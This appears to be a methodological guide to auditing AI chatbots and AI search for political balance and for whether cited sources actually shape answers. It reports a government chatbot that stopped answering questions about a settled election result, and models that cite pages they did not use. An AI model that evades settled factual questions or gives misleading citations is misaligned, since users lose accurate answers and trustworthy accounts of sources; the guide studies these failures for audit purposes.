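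Hoffmann and colleagues departed from the rule when they wrote 300 example answers for training a model. To build empathy between opponents, they let peer-reviewed studies and widespread moral positions count equally. One of their answers about lowering the US drinking age gives two sentences to each side and scored 4 out of 5 for neutrality. This looks closer to equal space than to due weight, although the project takes its name from Wikipedia's policy. Their best training method produced answers that scored 99% for neutrality, so getting a model to follow a standard may now be easier than agreeing on one. They leave open how neutrality should be defined.

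Judges can apply the same written standard very differently. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) gave four language models a definition based on Wikipedia's neutrality policy and asked them to rate 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians. Each pair had one article from Wikipedia and one from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. DeepSeek rated 87% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%. All four models, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia, so the comparison between the encyclopedias is more reliable than any estimate of the share of articles that are biased.

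Vlahos and colleagues also worried that a definition from Wikipedia would favour Wikipedia. When they removed it from the prompt for a sample of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same, which shows that including the definition made little difference. The result is weaker evidence that the judges were independent of Wikipedia's idea of neutrality, since they may have learned that idea from their training data.

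### False balance

The best-known objection to equal space comes from research on climate coverage. In *Balance as bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff coded 636 articles from four leading US newspapers, published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to global warming and the view that natural variation alone explains it. Scientists had long since moved towards the first view, so reporters who followed a professional norm of fairness misled their readers. Presenting two positions as comparable when the evidence strongly favours one is called false balance.

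Later studies suggest that the problem has shrunk, at least in newspapers. Maxwell Boykoff reported in 2007 that US newspapers were moving away from this kind of balance. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,856 articles published in five countries between 2005 and 2019 and found that about 90% represented the science accurately. Some conservative newspapers were markedly less accurate.

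Measuring balance by the space each view receives can count criticism of a view as support for it. *Beyond false balance* (Brüggemann and Engesser, 2017) found that journalists still mentioned people who deny human-caused warming but often presented them as outside the scientific mainstream. An AI answer could likewise spend a fifth of its length explaining why a claim is false. Auditors should therefore record whether each passage endorses, reports or rebuts a view, and should not count rebuttals towards the view they rebut.

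Readers may underestimate how much experts agree even when they are told the numbers. In an experiment by the psychologist Derek Koehler (2016), all participants saw how many experts took each side of an issue. Those who also read one comment from each side perceived less agreement among the experts than those who saw only the counts. An AI answer that says "most scientists agree" and then gives each side a paragraph could have the same effect.

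Equal space may still be right for some topics. Whether humans are warming the planet is a question of fact, but whether a country should tax fuel or build sea walls also depends on what people value. Giving both sides equal space is much easier to defend for policy questions like these.

### Sorting the questions

An auditor can sort questions into settled facts, open empirical questions and disputes of value with two tests:

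1. If two people agreed on every fact that anyone could measure, could they still reasonably disagree about the answer? If so, the question is at least partly a dispute of value.
2. If not, have several independent bodies reviewed the evidence and reached the same conclusion, with no serious contrary research still appearing? If so, the fact is settled. Otherwise the question is open.

For a settled fact, the right baseline is the evidence. An answer may report that some people believe otherwise, but it shouldn't present their belief as an equal alternative. For an open empirical question, the baseline is the range of expert estimates, including how uncertain each one is. For a dispute about values, the main options are to give each side equal space or to follow public opinion, and each side's factual claims are still judged by the evidence.

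Many contested topics combine empirical questions with questions of value, and an auditor has to separate them before choosing a standard of balance for each. In the drinking age debate, whether a limit of 21 reduces drinking among young people is an empirical question, but whether someone old enough to vote and join the army should be free to buy a beer is a question of value. An auditor who treats the whole topic as a dispute about values may excuse an answer that gets the health effects wrong, while one who treats it all as empirical may penalise an answer for mentioning freedom.

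Hoffmann and colleagues used a similar filter to choose their topics. They excluded questions that have a scientific consensus and questions that call some people's dignity into doubt. The remaining topics had to involve an ethical dilemma on which significant parts of the population disagree. They acknowledge that their choices reflect one country's politics. Gun control, for example, is far more divisive in the United States than in Europe.

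Sorting questions into settled and contested may itself become a political dispute. On 29 September 2026 the US government launched a chatbot on America.gov that at first contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Two days later, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the chatbot had stopped answering certain political questions and avoided commenting on past elections. Official counts and court rulings agree on who won in 2020, so the result is a settled fact. A president's denial makes the question politically sensitive but doesn't change the evidence, so an auditor who sorts questions by whether prominent people disagree would misclassify this one. The auditor should also report the chatbot's refusals separately rather than count them as balanced, because a refusal has no viewpoint shares to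 compare with a baseline.

When people disagree in good faith about how to classify a question, several sorters with different politics should classify the questions independently before anyone collects answers. Each sorter should have to cite evidence that meets the tests; otherwise, one stubborn sorter could turn any fact into an open question. The auditor can then score the answers to any questions still in dispute under both classifications. Suppose the sorters agree on 80 of 100 questions, and 24 of those 80 answers are one-sided. Of the other 20 answers, 5 are one-sided under one classification and 15 under the other. The overall rate of one-sided answers is then between 29% and 39%, and the auditor should publish that range.

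### Baselines from theories of democracy

Another way to choose a baseline is to start from the purpose the information should serve. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to news recommender systems. It uses the media scholar Natali Helberger's account of four theories of democracy and considers what readers should see under each. It treats no theory as inherently better and leaves the choice to the news organisation.

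| Theory | What news should do | Baseline for viewpoints | Distance of the 70/20/10 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Serve each person's own interests | None | – |
| Participatory | Prepare citizens to take part in society | Shares in society | 0.20 |
| Deliberative | Help people reason together | Equal shares | 0.37 |
| Critical | Give a platform to marginalised voices | Inverted shares | 0.59 |

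The distances use the invented public split of 50% support, 40% opposition and 10% mixed views. The last row shows one way to invert it, which is to divide 1 by each share and rescale the results to add up to 100%. This gives 14% to support, 17% to opposition and 69% to mixed views. The high share for mixed views is a problem for the critical baseline, since people with mixed views may be few without being marginalised.

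The comparison of viewpoints, called representation, is one of the five DART measures. Calibration compares the recommendations with what the user has read before, and fragmentation measures how much the stories shown differ between users. Activation measures how emotional the writing is, and alternative voices measures the presence of people from minority groups. The targets for these measures depend on the theory. For instance, a deliberative recommender should favour calm articles, while a critical one should favour emotional and provocative ones.

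The participatory target is meant to reflect society, but its formula compares recommendations with the pool of available articles. If the pool is 70/20/10 and the public is 50/40/10, the example answer scores a perfect 0 even though it over-represents support by 20 points. Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't correct for bias in the pool. An auditor with a good poll can compare the answer with the poll instead.

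*RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) revised the measures so that they all run from 0 to 1 and give more weight to the top of a list. It weights each item by its position, adds up the weights for each viewpoint and compares the resulting shares with the baseline, using the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In the earlier example of two supporting pages followed by two opposing ones, support has 72% of the weighted list with RADio's usual weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and 64% with the gentler logarithmic weights from the ranking measure in the previous section. *RADio* uses the steeper weights for people browsing news and notes that the gentler ones are said to suit searches, where users are more willing to scroll. An audit of AI search should therefore probably use the gentler ones.

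RADio also shows why a baseline needs a direction. For the critical theory, its developers look for a large divergence from the available articles. A random selection diverged most, at 0.26 for representation, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for four trained recommenders. But a list that leaves out every minority view can diverge as much as one that promotes them, and the researchers themselves call the idea that random selection suits critical values "moot". Measuring closeness to an inverted baseline, as DART does, avoids this. (The two papers also label calibration in opposite ways. "High" means a close match to the user's history in DART's table and a large divergence from it in RADio's.)

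The labels behind these scores were rough. RADio measured viewpoints by which politicians and parties an article mentioned, although an article can mention a politician only to attack them. It counted a person as a minority voice if the software couldn't find a Wikipedia page for them, which would include many people who belong to no minority. A theory of democracy can justify a baseline, but the score will still be a poor measure if the labels don't capture what matters under that theory.

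The same measures can be applied to frames, the angles from which articles tell a story. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron, 2025) uses 15 frames, such as crime, economics and morality. An answer about immigration could quote both sides equally while discussing only crime, and counting sides would not reveal this. The paper's automatic frame classifier was right 67% of the time on its original test set and 53% of the time on Portuguese news, so its labels are not yet reliable enough to use alone.

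### What governments and developers ask for

Official demands for political neutrality rarely name a baseline, but most imply one. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, tells US federal agencies what to require when they buy language models. Its first principle, truth-seeking, implies a baseline of evidence because it gives priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry and requires models to acknowledge uncertainty.

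The memo's second principle, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. It implies no particular mix of views. A 70/20/10 answer would break this rule only if the developer had intended the tilt, which an auditor can't learn from the answer. The memo sets no numerical limit on bias and no procedure for deciding which principle governs a disputed question.

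Under the memo, agencies that want more information may ask a vendor for the results of its own bias tests, such as tests using pairs of prompts on political topics. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

In a paired test, an auditor might ask a model for the best case for a policy and the best case against it, then compare the answers. Each answer is the baseline for the other, so the test needs no poll or expert survey. It works well for disputes about values. On a settled fact it can reward the wrong behaviour, because a model passes if it argues equally well for a true claim and a false one, but may fail if it corrects the false claim.

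Graders can also disagree about what counts as equal treatment. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check in which Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the same answers to 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. An auditor should therefore score tone and helpfulness separately, since politely evading one side's request treats the two sides unequally.

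OpenAI's broader standard, stated in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), is that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction and should be objective by default, with the user in control. MediaPost describes three forms that bias took in the company's tests: the model presented political views as its own, used language that amplified the user's slant, or emphasised one side where several perspectives were warranted ("asymmetric coverage"). Counting asymmetric coverage as bias suggests a standard close to equal space, but only for questions that someone has already judged to deserve several perspectives.

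The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has proposed a standard based on what users expect. It invited comments until 31 July 2026 on a policy statement about how the law on deceptive business practices applies to AI (FTC, 2026). In the FTC's view, consumers reasonably expect objectivity and accuracy, so a company that distorts its system's outputs for undisclosed ideological aims could be deceiving them. According to *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, companies could comply by disclosing such aims repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously. Under this standard, an openly partisan chatbot could be lawful while a less slanted one that advertises its objectivity might not be. An auditor would have to judge a system's answers against what the company promised, which means studying its marketing as well.

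Another possible standard is whether people on each side think an answer is fair. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) calls this "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on both sides. Stray argues that accuracy alone isn't enough, because a writer can deceive people using only true facts. This standard doesn't require deciding how many words each side deserves.

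Judging balance by approval from both sides still requires a choice when high approval and equal approval conflict. Suppose 80% of supporters and 70% of opponents approve of one answer, while 60% of each side approve of another. The first answer is more popular with both sides, but only the second has equal approval. Approval can also conflict with accuracy, since people may call an answer unfair because it contradicts a false belief. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports a related proposal to measure how slanted users think models are and adjust the models accordingly. Users' perceptions of slant can conflict with accuracy in the same way. Both approaches are best kept for disputes of value and for open questions whose factual claims someone has checked.

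### Reporting results under several baselines

Reasonable people will prefer different baselines, so an audit should report results against several of them, without averaging the scores. Suppose a second system answers the same question with 50% support, 40% opposition and 10% mixed views.

| Baseline | First answer (70/20/10) | Second answer (50/40/10) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0.37 | 0.23 |
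| Public opinion | 0.20 | 0 |
| Expert opinion | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Web pages | 0 | 0.20 |

The second answer is closer to equal space and public opinion, and the first is closer to expert opinion and the web. The averages, 0.19 and 0.21, make the systems look almost equally balanced and hide that they follow different standards. To say which system is better, the auditor has to name the baseline that fits the question and explain why. The auditor should choose the baseline before seeing the answers.

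Some findings hold under all four baselines. For example, an answer with 95% support and 5% opposition gives support too much space by 5 to 62 percentage points, depending on the baseline. Such findings deserve the most prominence because a critic can't dismiss them by preferring a different baseline.

Baselines have margins of error too. If 36 of 40 surveyed experts support the policy, the 95% interval for expert support runs from about 77% to 96%. An answer with 70% support is then between 7 and 26 points short of the expert standard. An auditor who treats the survey's 90% as exact will make the shortfall look more certain than it is.

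Averages over many topics need similar care. If a system gives support for rent control 20 points too much space and support for a border wall 20 points too little, the average error in support is zero, although both errors favour the American left. Before averaging, the auditor should recode each error by the political side that benefits, and also report the average size of the errors. For a single topic, the clearest report often gives the comparisons without a verdict, as in "Support received 70% of the space, 20 points more than in a national poll and 20 points less than in a survey of experts."

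## Checking whether the cited sources shape the answer

Suppose an answer about charging drivers to enter a city makes 20 factual claims and links to five pages. Sixteen of the claims appear only on the transport ministry's page, and each of the other four pages supplies one. The ministry's share of the claims is 80% and the others have 5% each, so the effective number of sources (order 2) is about 1.5, compared with 5 if we count each link equally.

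A narrow answer can come with a long list of sources because some systems choose which sources to list after writing the answer. *MegaMem* (2026) describes a system that finishes its answer and then keeps only the documents that directly support it. Without this filtering, the average number of listed documents rose from 2.31 to 5.00 but answer quality stayed the same, so more than half of the longer list was unnecessary.

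A page can also shape an answer without being cited. A model might take its account of a dispute from a newspaper investigation but cite only an official page that confirms the figures.

### Matching claims to pages

The usual check compares the text of the answer with the text of the cited pages.

1. Split the answer into single claims. "The charge began in May and cut traffic by a fifth" becomes two claims.
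2. Fetch every cited page and divide it into passages of about 100 words.
3. Have a language model estimate the probability that each passage supports each claim. For each claim, keep the page's highest value.
4. Average these values over all the claims to get one support score for each page.

Equal Coverage (EC) measures how far the pages' scores differ:

EC = (1/K) × Σ |pₖ − p̄|

Here K is the number of cited pages, pₖ is the support score of page k, and p̄ is the average score. If three pages score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the average is 0.5 and the scores differ from it by 0.3, 0 and 0.3, so EC is 0.6/3 = 0.2. Despite the name, a higher value means less equal coverage.

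An EC of 0 isn't always a good result. An answer gets 0 if it has only one source, if its sources are copies of one report, or if none of them supports anything it says. EC therefore needs to appear next to the average support score and the number of independent sources.

Coverage Parity (CP) measures whether some kinds of source have an overall advantage across many answers. For each kind of source, the auditor averages pₖ − p̄ over all the answers, then averages the absolute values of the results. Suppose two answers each cite a Wikipedia page and a forum thread. If Wikipedia scores 0.7 and the forum 0.3 both times, EC and CP are both 0.2. If the scores are swapped in the second answer, EC is still 0.2, but CP falls to 0 because the differences cancel out.

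Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed both measures in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* to test whether summaries treat groups of documents fairly, such as positive and negative reviews. Their version of EC compares each group's average with the overall average, which suits an audit of viewpoints better than comparing single pages. Suppose an answer cites three pages in favour of the charge, with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and one page against it, with a score of 0.1. The overall average is 0.55, and the group averages are 0.70 for the pages in favour and 0.10 for the page against, so EC is (0.15 + 0.45)/2 = 0.30.

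### Which cited pages the summaries match

In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang and colleagues scored answers to 1,100 of their 11,000 queries for each of two systems, GPT-4o-mini with web search and AI Overviews. Average EC was 0.164 for GPT and 0.177 for AI Overviews, a statistically significant difference. But Google shows overviews for only some queries, so the two averages covered different sets of queries. On the 338 queries scored for both systems, the averages were 0.159 and 0.166, a difference that chance could easily produce. These results are therefore not good evidence that either system uses its sources more evenly.

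Average support still differed on the matched queries, at 0.500 for GPT and 0.440 for AI Overviews. This score measures how much of the answer each page supports, not how much of the page reaches the answer, so it can't establish Huang and colleagues' conclusion that AI Overviews capture less of the content of their sources. It also tends to fall as the number of sources rises, and AI Overviews cited about five per answer, compared with GPT's 2.7. A fully sourced answer would score 0.5 if two pages each supported a different half of it, but 0.2 if five pages each supported a different fifth.

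The parity results compare each page with the others in the same answer. Wikipedia scored 2.6 percentage points above average in GPT's answers and 5.4 points above in AI Overviews. Social media and forum pages scored 22.1 points below average in AI Overviews, and GPT rarely cited them. Pages of under 200 words scored 13.4 points below average with GPT and 17.7 points below with AI Overviews.

Huang and colleagues warn that much of the result for short pages comes from keeping the highest value in step 3, which gives long pages more chances to match. If 3% of irrelevant passages get a high value by mistake, a page with two passages has a 6% chance of at least one false match, and a page with 30 has a 60% chance. When the researchers averaged over passages instead, in a smaller sample, the shortfall for short pages in AI Overviews shrank from 21.7 points to 1.1. With GPT, a shortfall of 14.8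 points became an advantage of 1.8.

Averaging has the opposite flaw, since its other passages lower the score of a long page with one perfect passage. So neither version shows whether these systems neglect short pages.

Page length could also explain part of the results for Wikipedia and forums. Wikipedia articles are often long, while software that copies a forum thread may get only a few posts. Researchers could check this by scoring the same pages against claims from unrelated answers and subtracting any support found, since nearly all of it would be false. Huang and colleagues also used an existing method without having people check its output on their data. The 22-point gap is large enough to take seriously, but its exact size is doubtful.

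### Pages that systems find but don't cite

In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss and colleagues define the attribution gap as the number of relevant pages a system visited minus the number it cited. They calculated it for about 14,000 answers that Search Arena collected in March and April 2025.

| | Pages visited (median) | Pages cited (median) | Gap (median) | Answers with no citation |
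|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| Gemini | 4 | 0 | 4 | 92% |
| Perplexity's Sonar | 10 | 5 | 5 | 11% |

Strauss and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's gap of zero to OpenAI's trimmed logs, since the gap is always zero when a log lists only the cited pages. The Gemini figures are for its API, and a link in the text counted as a citation only if it also appeared in the log. The audit of trending searches from later that year found that a much smaller share of Gemini answers lacked citations.

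The gap is also calculated as if every visited page deserved credit, although a page may only repeat what a cited page says. The gap measured from the logs can therefore be too large or too small. Comparisons between versions of a model on the same question are more informative. Each additional page visited brought 0.19 to 0.45 more citations, depending on the version, which suggests that developers have considerable control over how much their systems cite.

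To find out whether uncited pages contain what the answer says, an auditor has to compare their text with its claims. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, did this with conversations that 613 users had donated, and with 1,000 prompts sent through the companies' APIs. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT cited 13% of the search results it received, Claude 20%, DeepSeek 34% and Grok 2%. (Grok's model cited 26% through the API, another case in which the API is a poor guide to the product.)

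For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support in an uncited search result but not in any cited page. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in either. The claims with no support were less accurate. ChatGPT's averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation right after them and 3.33 for claims supported only by uncited results.

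People agreed with 93% of the automated judgements in a sample. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had each company's own models judge its conversations, so differences between the platforms may partly reflect differences between the models judging them. Also, when an uncited page supports a claim, the model may have learned the fact in training rather than from that page.

### Citations that don't support the claim

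Three analyses of AI Overviews disagree about how often the cited pages support the text. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, checked 98,020 claims. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that the AI company Oumi checked 4,876 claims for the New York Times. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, checked 12,175 statements about health.

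| Questions | Text that had to support the claim | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| Trending searches, March–April | Any readable page the overview cited | 89% |
| Difficult factual questions, early 2026 | The passages that Google's links pointed to | 67% |
| Health questions, September | The pages cited for that statement | 57%, after correction |

The fall from 89% to 57% doesn't show that AI Overviews got worse during the year, because the studies checked support differently. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any cited page, so a claim with a misplaced link still passed. Oumi checked only the linked passages, so a claim would fail if its support was in the next paragraph. The health questions were also long and often complicated, and support was lower for the more complex ones.

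Of the claims in the largest study, 7.0% did not appear in the cited text, 2.7% contradicted it, and 1.4% had conflicting sources. Contradictions are the most serious of these errors and the least likely to result from the auditor not reading the full page.

Small error rates per claim add up over a whole answer. The Google overviews that Oumi tested contained about three claims each, and only 39% of the overviews answered the question correctly and had support for every claim. On 158 questions that Oumi asked in both late 2025 and early 2026, the share of correct overviews rose from 89% to 94% after Google switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share that were correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Although the sample is small, it shows why an auditor shouldn't use accuracy as a substitute for checking citations.

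Errors by the judge can change the result a great deal. In the health study, a program called HallOumi judged 47.1% of the cited statements to be supported. The researchers then checked 100 statements by hand. Of the 67 that people considered supported, HallOumi had recognised 51, or 76.1%. Of the other 33, it had wrongly accepted 3, or 9.1%. The corrected rate is

(47.1 − 9.1) / (76.1 − 9.1) = 56.7%

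The 95% interval is wide, from 45% to 69%, mainly because the correction depends on only 100 statements. Checking several hundred by hand would have narrowed the interval more than collecting thousands of additional overviews.

The rate also leaves out statements without citations, which made up about a quarter of the statements in the health overviews, not counting headings and conversational phrases.

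Partial support is another source of disagreement. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models on biomedical research questions and examined 4,649 citations to real papers. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. The share of supported citations is therefore 37% or 84%, depending on whether an auditor counts partial support. A second model acting as judge rated the cited paper as the wrong one in only 10.6% of cases.

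### Paywalls and other unreadable pages

A search company's software may receive the full text of a paywalled article when the auditor can see only the first two paragraphs. If the auditor then counts every claim from the hidden part as unsupported, the audit understates how well the sources support the answer. Xu and colleagues used whatever text was visible, and paywalls affected fewer than 1% of the pages in their study.

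The study excluded social platforms because they often require a login and block automated copying. This left a bigger gap, since Facebook, Instagram and YouTube alone supplied 12.8% of the references. A claim that came only from a YouTube video would count as missing from the sources, so the 7.0% figure is probably somewhat too high.

Agnoli and colleagues recorded a statement as indeterminate if the readable pages didn't support it and at least one cited page was unreadable. There were 2,618 of these, in addition to the 12,175 statements they could judge. Before the correction for HallOumi's errors, the share of cited statements with support was between 39%, if none of the indeterminate statements had support, and 56%, if all of them did. Publishing this range is better than dropping the unreadable pages, because sites that block copying may differ from those that allow it.

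### Removing or changing a source

In the health study, how well the sources supported an overview was unrelated to its score on criteria written by physicians. Overviews without citations scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness, about the same as the 39.2% for those with them. Perhaps Gemini often answers from memory and finds matching pages afterwards, though it may have learned from the same pages during training. Comparing an overview with its cited pages can't test this, because a page that states a fact will match the claim whether or not the model used it.

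*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited page supports the claim, and faithful if the page also helped lead the model to make that claim. The paper uses "post-rationalization" for cases where a model answers from memory and then cites a page that agrees. In its experiment, up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized.

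An auditor can test a page's influence by removing it and generating the answer again. Answers vary from run to run, so the auditor needs to generate several with the page and several without it. If a claim appears in 18 of 20 answers with the page and 6 of 20 without it, the page raises the claim's frequency by 60 percentage points. This test can also detect influence that matching the answer's sentences to the page would miss. For example, a page about congestion might lead the model to discuss traffic instead of air quality, even if no sentence in the answer comes from the page.

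With access to a model's probabilities, the auditor can avoid generating new answers. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the standard score for a source:

score = ln P(answer, given all sources) − ln P(answer, given all but this one)

If removing a page lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.60 to 0.15, the score is ln 4, or 1.39. A score near 0 means the answer was about as likely without the page.

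A page can score near 0 even if the model used it. If seven pages carry the same AP report, removing any one of them leaves six copies, so each page appears to have no influence. The auditor should remove all the copies together. Even then, the answer may stay the same because the model learned the fact in training.

Changing the source avoids both problems. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a fact, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the model gave the replacement, it had used the passages, and if it gave the original fact, it had answered from memory. They tested six open models on 800 questions each, and the share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

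Those rates depend on how implausible the change is. For one model, the share of answers from memory was 4.6% when the new date was 2 to 5 years off, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. Small changes are probably closer to normal use, because it is reasonable to distrust a page that moves an event by more than a century. The auditor also has to change every copy of the fact. Abbas and colleagues at first left the passage titles unchanged, which roughly doubled the measured rates. Larger models may detect the manipulation anyway. In about a quarter of cases, answers from the largest model tested, with 14 billion parameters, gave both dates and disputed the source.

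In the four larger models, between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages, so a citation is no evidence that the model used the page. Programs that check whether a source supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying the claims from memory. Abbas and colleagues see this as an unavoidable limit of checking support. Their argument holds for ordinary pages, where the model's memory and the source agree, so a checker has no mismatch to find. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because the altered passages no longer contained the date in the answer, and a careful checker should have noticed.

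An outsider can't remove or edit a page in the live search behind ChatGPT or AI Overviews. The closest substitute is to give archived copies of the cited pages to a similar model through an API, which tests the model but not the whole product. In an audit of viewpoints, it makes sense to remove one side at a time. Suppose an answer about zoos cites four pages for them and four against, and the auditor removes the four opposing pages. If the new answers still argue that captivity harms animals, the model can make that case without those pages. If the argument disappears, the opposing pages were shaping what the answer said.

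## Testing whether a score is valid and hard to game

A score is valid for a claim if it measures what the claim is about. An invalid score can still be precise and easy to reproduce, as American media regulators learned when a court examined their measure of viewpoint diversity.

### A diversity score that failed in court

In the early 2000s, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limited which combinations of newspapers and broadcasters one company could own in the same area. When it rewrote those limits in 2003, it adapted the HHI into a "Diversity Index" to identify places where a merger would cost residents too many viewpoints. The calculation had four steps:

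1. Weight each medium by its popularity as a source of local news in a survey. Television got 33.8%, radio 24.9%, daily newspapers 20.2%, the internet 12.5% and weekly newspapers 8.6%.
2. Divide each medium's weight equally among its outlets. New York had 23 television stations, so each got 4.3% of television's weight, or about 1.5% of the total.
3. Add up the shares of outlets with the same owner. ABC's television station and four radio stations had 3.1% between them.
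4. Square each owner's share and add the results.

In 2004 a federal appeals court sent the new limits back to the FCC in *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC*. The main problem was step 2. The Congressional Research Service (2006) quotes the court's objection to "an unjustified assumption that media outlets of the same type make an equal contribution". Under that assumption, a community college's television station had a 1.5% share of New York's media, more than the 1.4% for the New York Times Company's newspaper and radio station together.

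The FCC had described its index as "consumer-centric" because it used data on where Americans get their news, but it used those data only to compare types of media, not individual outlets. The FCC argued that current audiences are a poor guide to future ones because people switch outlets easily and any station could start carrying more news. That is a reasonable argument for measuring what people could choose. The court replied that the FCC had relied on current habits in step 1 and had no evidence that stations often change how much news they carry.

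Assuming equal shares also hides which mergers would increase concentration most. In a town with five separately owned television stations, the shares of the local news audience might be 50%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 0%. A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two stations' shares. If each station is assigned a 20% share, any merger of two stations adds 800 points. With the actual shares, a merger of the two largest adds 3,000 points, and a merger involving the station with no news audience adds none.

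The court also faulted the FCC for leaving out cable channels because few of them carried independent local news, while counting the internet, where most local news came from the websites of newspapers and television stations already in the index. It found that the FCC had applied the scores inconsistently, too. In markets with five television stations, the FCC allowed a kind of merger that raised the average score by 393 points and banned another that raised it by 376. A dissenting judge thought the flaws were harmless because the FCC had called the index merely a useful tool, but the majority found no other basis for the limits. The majority advised the FCC to invite public comment on any new index before using it.

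An audit of AI answers repeats the mistake in step 2 if it gives every citation equal weight. A link in the first sentence then counts as much as one hidden behind a button, and a page that supplied one claim counts as much as a page that supplied sixteen. Weighting pages by their prominence, or by the share of claims they support, is more realistic, though those weights also contain errors. A sensible auditor will calculate the score with equal weights and with at least one realistic set. If the choice of weights changes which of two systems scores higher, the auditor has to justify the weights before calling either system more diverse.

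### Checks on the score itself

An auditor can test a score by applying it to source lists built to be diverse or narrow. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, assembled a suitable collection for an experiment on readers. For each of three disputed topics, such as universal health care, they gathered 47 documents and agreed on labels for them: 18 supporting, 20 opposing and 9 neutral. An auditor can use such a collection to build a series of ten-document lists, starting with all ten in favour and replacing one at a time until all ten are against. A score that measures closeness to an even split should change at every step and be best when five documents are in favour and five are against.

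This test can reveal that a labeller misses more pages on one side than the other. If the labeller recognises 90% of supporting pages but only 60% of opposing ones, a list with four supporting and six opposing pages will look balanced, because the labeller will find an average of 3.6 on each side. The ranking measure nDJS would also fail, since it gives its best score to a list with only one side. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because real pages are messier than pages chosen for their clear positions.

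The auditor can also check the score against human judgment by showing people two answers to the same question, asking which gives the wider range of views, and counting how often the score favours the same answer. A match on 70 of 100 pairs is poor if two judges agree with each other on 95, but about as good as possible if they agree on 72. The judges should have a list of the known viewpoints, because it is hard to notice that an argument is missing if you have never heard it.

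Agreement between two measures is weaker evidence that they are valid when both use the same data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed a randomised experiment on the Washington Post's website in October and November 2024. Of 37,561 readers who searched the site, some saw ordinary results, and others saw an AI answer above them with links to up to five articles. AI answers made reading more varied by both concentration measures. The average reader's effective number of topics rose from 4.6 to 5.5, and the Gini coefficient fell from 0.953 to 0.940. But both measures use the same data on topics, so any error in those data affects both.

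The figures above include the topics of every AI answer shown to a reader, whether or not they read it, and those topics are inferred from the articles the answer cites. Lee and colleagues ran a more revealing check by counting only the articles people opened. Each person's reading was then no longer less concentrated, although reading across the whole group still was. The experiment is good evidence that AI answers put more topics in front of each reader, but not that each reader chose a wider range of articles. It also covers the topics in one newspaper's archive, so it can't show whether people encountered more publishers or viewpoints.

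Some conclusions survive a change of unit. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, compared the sources that ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity cited for the same questions on the same day. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.008 for pages and 0.027 for domains. The second figure is over three times the first, but by either unit the systems had almost nothing in common. (Tannenbaum works at Aiso Boost, which tracks brands in AI answers, and all 15 questions were about software for doing that, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere.)

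Researchers can test whether a ranking depends on a few doubtful stance labels by changing labels at random at the labeller's known error rates, recalculating the scores, and repeating this a thousand times. If System A beats System B in 990 of the repetitions, random labelling errors are unlikely to explain its lead. If it wins in only 700, the ranking is too uncertain to publish.

### Whether the score predicts what readers learn or believe

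A diversity score could pass all these checks and still measure something that makes no difference to readers. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock results pages about four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary stressing benefits, some had one stressing harms, and some had none. The ordinary results below were balanced. Both kinds of summary moved attitudes in the direction they stressed, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The average person who saw a summary of benefits would therefore have a more favourable attitude than roughly 60% of those who saw no summary.

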